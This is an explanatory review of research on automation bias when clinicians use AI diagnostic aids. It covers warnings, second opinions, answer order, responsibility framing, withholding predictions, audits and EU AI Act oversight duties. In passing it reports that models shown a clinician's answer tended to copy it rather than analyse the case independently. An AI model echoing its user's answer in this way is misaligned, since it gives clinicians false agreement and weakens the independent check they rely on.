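Clinicians may follow wrong AI advice even when it comes with an accurate warning. In an experiment published in 2023, 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on 200 MRI scans, with and without an AI aid. The screen showed the aid's confidence, based on how often similar outputs had been right, and the researchers had told the clinicians not to rely on the aid when its confidence was low. The aid still misled them most often when the displayed confidence was only 25%. Overall, it raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, but when it was wrong and they had been right without it, they adopted its error about a quarter of the time. All 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards denied that the aid had misled them.

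Warnings can also cause clinicians to reject good advice. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, a 2025 randomised trial, had pharmacists check whether simulated prescriptions contained the right medicine. Those who saw how uncertain the AI was were more likely to reject a correctly filled prescription, despite its advice to accept, than pharmacists who saw only its verdict or had no AI. But pharmacists who saw only the verdict sometimes relied on it too much, particularly when the AI had missed a wrong medicine.

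### Asking again or asking another model

A clinician can do a similar check without special software by asking the same model again or asking a different one. The table shows what would happen if a model got 100 of 1,000 yes/no questions wrong and the check was also wrong 10% of the time. A check "questions" an answer when the two differ.

| Check | Correlation of errors (*ρ*) | Wrong answers questioned | Right answers questioned |
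|---|---|---|---|
| Same model again, all errors random | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Physician's independent answer | 0.3 | 63 | 63 |
| Different model | 0.7 | 27 | 27 |
| Same model again, all errors systematic | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation of 0.3 comes from the earlier comparisons of people with models. The 0.7 is near the lower end of the correlations that *Can You Trust What You See?* found between pairs of models judging images. Gorbett and colleagues found much lower correlations between pairs of smaller models, so the benefit of a second model depends heavily on the task and on which two models the clinician uses.

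When the two error rates are equal, half of all disagreements concern an answer that was right. A disagreement is therefore a reason to look for more evidence, not to switch answers. If the clinician orders a test after each disagreement, the second model in the table leads to 54 tests per 1,000 questions, only 27 of which follow a wrong answer.

People tend to overvalue agreement, which makes it more dangerous. The Danish physicians in Huang's survey counted overlapping evidence twice, despite an on-screen note about the overlap. Telling clinicians that two models share training data might be just as ineffective.

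A second model that sees the first model's answer may copy it, as models copied clinicians' suggestions in Lopez's experiment. The models used for Qazi's traffic light all saw the recommendation before rating it. A clinician could make the check more independent, at no extra cost, by giving the second model only the case in a new session.

### Who answers first

Many researchers recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared this order with the reverse. Between December 2024 and January 2025, 70 US physicians worked on up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Of these, 27 saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 first answered using ordinary references, then entered their answers and saw the AI's. The system also listed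 where the physician and the AI agreed and disagreed, and criticised each diagnosis.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary references only | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Physicians scored higher with the AI than with ordinary references, whether they saw its advice first or second. The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). But on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the advice first scored 8.9 points higher than those who saw it second (1.1 to 16).

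Anchoring would also produce this result, so it isn't clear evidence against having physicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. The AI alone outscored unaided physicians by 12 points, so physicians who stayed close to its answer would usually gain. Doing so would be harmful when the AI was wrong, but the trial had too few cases to show much about that. A hospital that wants the highest average score from a good model might therefore show the AI's answer first, while one worried about the model's errors might have physicians commit first.

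A physician who answers before seeing the AI's advice has a chance to notice a systematic error in it, because the two answers will differ whenever the physician does not make the same error. After seeing the AI's second opinion, physicians improved their score for the diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases but lowered it in 12 (8% of the total). Even so, 97% of the physicians said that the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in their list of diagnoses.

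The model's second opinion also depended on the physician's answer. The researchers had instructed the model to analyse the case separately, but in a sample of cases, its answer included all of the physician's recommended next steps 52% of the time when it answered second, compared with 24% when it answered first. A better design would run the model on the case alone and hide its answer until the physician had written their own.

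Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's advice takes some extra time. Physicians spent an average of 688 seconds per case when they committed first and 631 seconds when they saw the advice first, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became significant. An extra minute and a half per patient is a lot in a busy clinic, so doctors there might skip committing to an answer first.

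Delaying advice can also cause people to ignore it. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested this outside medicine by having people judge whether two photographs showed the same face. Showing the AI's advice later, or only on request, could reduce over-reliance. But participants also rejected more correct advice or never saw it, and their overall performance did not change.

### Dividing responsibility

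The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with accountability and other factors. A hospital might therefore try to reduce it by changing who answers for mistakes. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) tested this with 96 physicians in China between December 2025 and January 2026. Each physician diagnosed ten cases adapted from the national licensing exam, saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasons, and could then revise their own.

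The researchers randomly assigned 24 physicians to each of four groups. One group read that the physician was fully responsible for the outcome, and another read that the physician and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally. A third, the "dynamic" group, received a reminder about responsibility when a physician's diagnosis differed from the AI's. The control group read no such statement.

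| Group | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 15.0 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 19.3 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 38.3 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 4.0 |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no detectable difference. The dynamic group was 12.5 points more accurate than the control group (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7), and its confidence was closer to its accuracy. Equal responsibility significantly widened the gap between confidence and accuracy and may have lowered accuracy too.

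The dynamic reminder may not have worked by reducing over-reliance. Physicians in that group agreed with the AI more often than the control group did, and revised more of their diagnoses. They may have gained mostly by accepting good advice they would otherwise have rejected. But the equal responsibility group also agreed and revised more often, and it had the lowest accuracy of the four groups. If GPT-5.2 was usually right, more revisions should have helped that group too. Separate results for right and wrong advice might have explained the contrast, but Liu and Wu do not report them. With 24 physicians per group, some of the contrast could also be due to chance.

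The confidence figures also need caution. Liu and Wu define the gap as the difference between a physician's confidence and the correctness of the answer, scored 1 for right and 0 for wrong. They probably compared each physician's average confidence with their average accuracy, because a gap of 4 points averaged over individual answers would mean that physicians were almost certain of nearly every right answer and had almost no confidence in the wrong ones. Comparing averages is a much weaker measure of whether a physician knew which answers to doubt.

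A reminder triggered by disagreement cannot catch an error that the physician and the AI share. When the two diagnoses matched, the system moved on to the next case. The reminder could help with a systematic AI error that the physician does not share, because it makes the physician think again before giving up a right answer. Liu and Wu warn that physicians might start to ignore the reminder after seeing it often.

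### Withholding advice

A developer who knows when an aid is likely to be wrong could hide its answer in those cases. In the knee-scan experiment, the aid scored each scan from 0 (no tear) to 1 (tear), and it misled clinicians more often than it corrected them when the score was between about 0.10 and 0.88. Only 16 of the 200 scans fell in this range. The researchers estimated that if the aid's answer had been hidden on those scans, clinicians would have adopted 77 of its errors instead of 132 and still made 806 of the 833 corrections.

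No clinician used the aid with its answers hidden, so this apparently excellent trade-off is only an estimate. The researchers chose the range and estimated its benefit from the same readings, and they assumed that clinicians would respond to a hidden answer as if they had no AI. More than half of the harmful changes would also have remained, because the aid gave wrong answers with high confidence on those scans, and hiding answers based on the aid's own score cannot remove systematic errors of that kind.

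Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, tested the effect of hiding a model's inaccurate predictions from physicians. They asked 259 hospital physicians to diagnose and choose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure in written cases. Each physician assessed three patients without AI, then six with it. Overall, 75% of the model's 135 predictions were right, but the researchers selected a group of 28 of which only about 10% were right. Physicians saw these 28 predictions in half of the experimental conditions, and in the other half they saw the message "the model defers to you" instead.

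Where the predictions were bad, physicians were 66% accurate without AI, 56% accurate when they saw the predictions and 64% accurate when the system hid them. Each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points. Hiding bad predictions seems to have prevented most of the harm to overall accuracy, but it changed the kind of mistakes physicians made. They missed 18% more diagnoses and 35% more necessary treatments than they did without AI, but made fewer false-positive decisions. Perhaps they took the lack of a prediction as a sign that the disease was unlikely.

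The experiment shows how physicians respond to a system that can identify its own weak points. The researchers picked out the bad predictions themselves, by comparing them with the correct diagnoses. A hospital would have to find the weak points with an audit. If it found predictions that were right only 10% of the time, it could do even better by fixing the model or reversing those answers.

Withholding AI predictions also becomes less useful as models improve. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a 2026 simulation study, tested a separate program that hides an AI's doubtful predictions. Hiding them helped when the person was more accurate than the AI, but otherwise it was better to show every prediction.

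### Audits by patient group

An audit against a reference standard can reveal a systematic error even if every clinician and every model shares it, provided the audit covers enough cases (at least 149 in the earlier example). Someone then has to recognise the pattern, which is easier if the auditor compares error rates between groups, such as patients over 80 or scans from one make of scanner.

Each group needs enough verified cases. If an aid is wrong on five of 50 patients in a group, its true error rate there could plausibly be from 3% to 22%. Comparing many groups also produces false alarms. If an auditor checks 20 non-overlapping groups in which the aid works equally well, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. After a suspicious result, the hospital should therefore check a second sample from the same group before changing anything.

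Gurney and colleagues provide the best evidence that audit results would help the person using the aid. They compared five descriptions, and the one that gave the AI's performance on earlier cases similar to the current one improved decisions. It was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident, which is when a traffic light based on confidence fails. Participants used the system better but did not report understanding it any better.

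A hospital would need an archive of about 1,000 verified cases to show a clinician the aid's record on 20 patients like the current one, if such patients make up 2% of the total. Clinicians would lose little time, since someone else would do the checking. But the experiment was a controlled study, not an audit in a working hospital, so it does not show how often real audits find a blind spot, what they cost or whether patients benefit.

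### Measures against over-testing

None of these trials measured whether clinicians ordered fewer unnecessary tests. Everett's scoring scheme, for example, gave points for up to three appropriate next steps but deducted none for the harm or cost of unnecessary tests. Jabbour's 2025 experiment came closest, because physicians made fewer false-positive decisions when the model deferred to them, but missed treatments also rose, which was a serious drawback.

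A simple approach is to show fewer flags. The Swedish mammography trial did this without recalling many more healthy women, but it did not compare different settings, so the low false-alarm rate may have had other causes. Telling a model to avoid unnecessary tests seems less dependable, since such instructions had mixed results in Abaluck's Nigerian experiment.

An aid could also show the expected yield of the next test, the number of patients out of 100 who would turn out to have the disease. This could correct the large overestimates that physicians made in Morgan's survey.

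The figure has to come from patients like the one the doctor is seeing. In the earlier example of the harmless scar, showing the overall figure of 15.5% would encourage a useless test, while showing "1 of the last 50 flagged patients with this scar had the disease" would discourage it. Fifty verified patients would usually be enough to notice the difference, since about eight would have the disease if the overall figure applied.

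Displaying the yield might also help doctors who order tests because they fear blame for overruling a flag, since they could enter the figure in the patient's record. These possible benefits are untested, and doctors may ignore a correct figure on the screen, as the Danish physicians did with the note.

### Legal requirements

*Beyond Automation*, a paper on medical responsibility, summarises the two main provisions on automation bias in the European Union's AI Act. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people should be able to understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

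Hospitals have time to prepare for the EU's duties on high-risk AI systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Training staff and naming a responsible person are the easiest parts of these duties to document, but experimental support for them is weak. The physicians in Qazi's 2025 trial still followed planted errors after 20 hours of training, and Liu and Wu's statement of full responsibility had no detectable effect. *Beyond Automation* argues that clinicians cannot supervise a system properly unless they have enough knowledge, time, information and independence to challenge it. The aid's record on similar patients is the information most likely to help with a systematic error, but a clinician cannot collect it alone.
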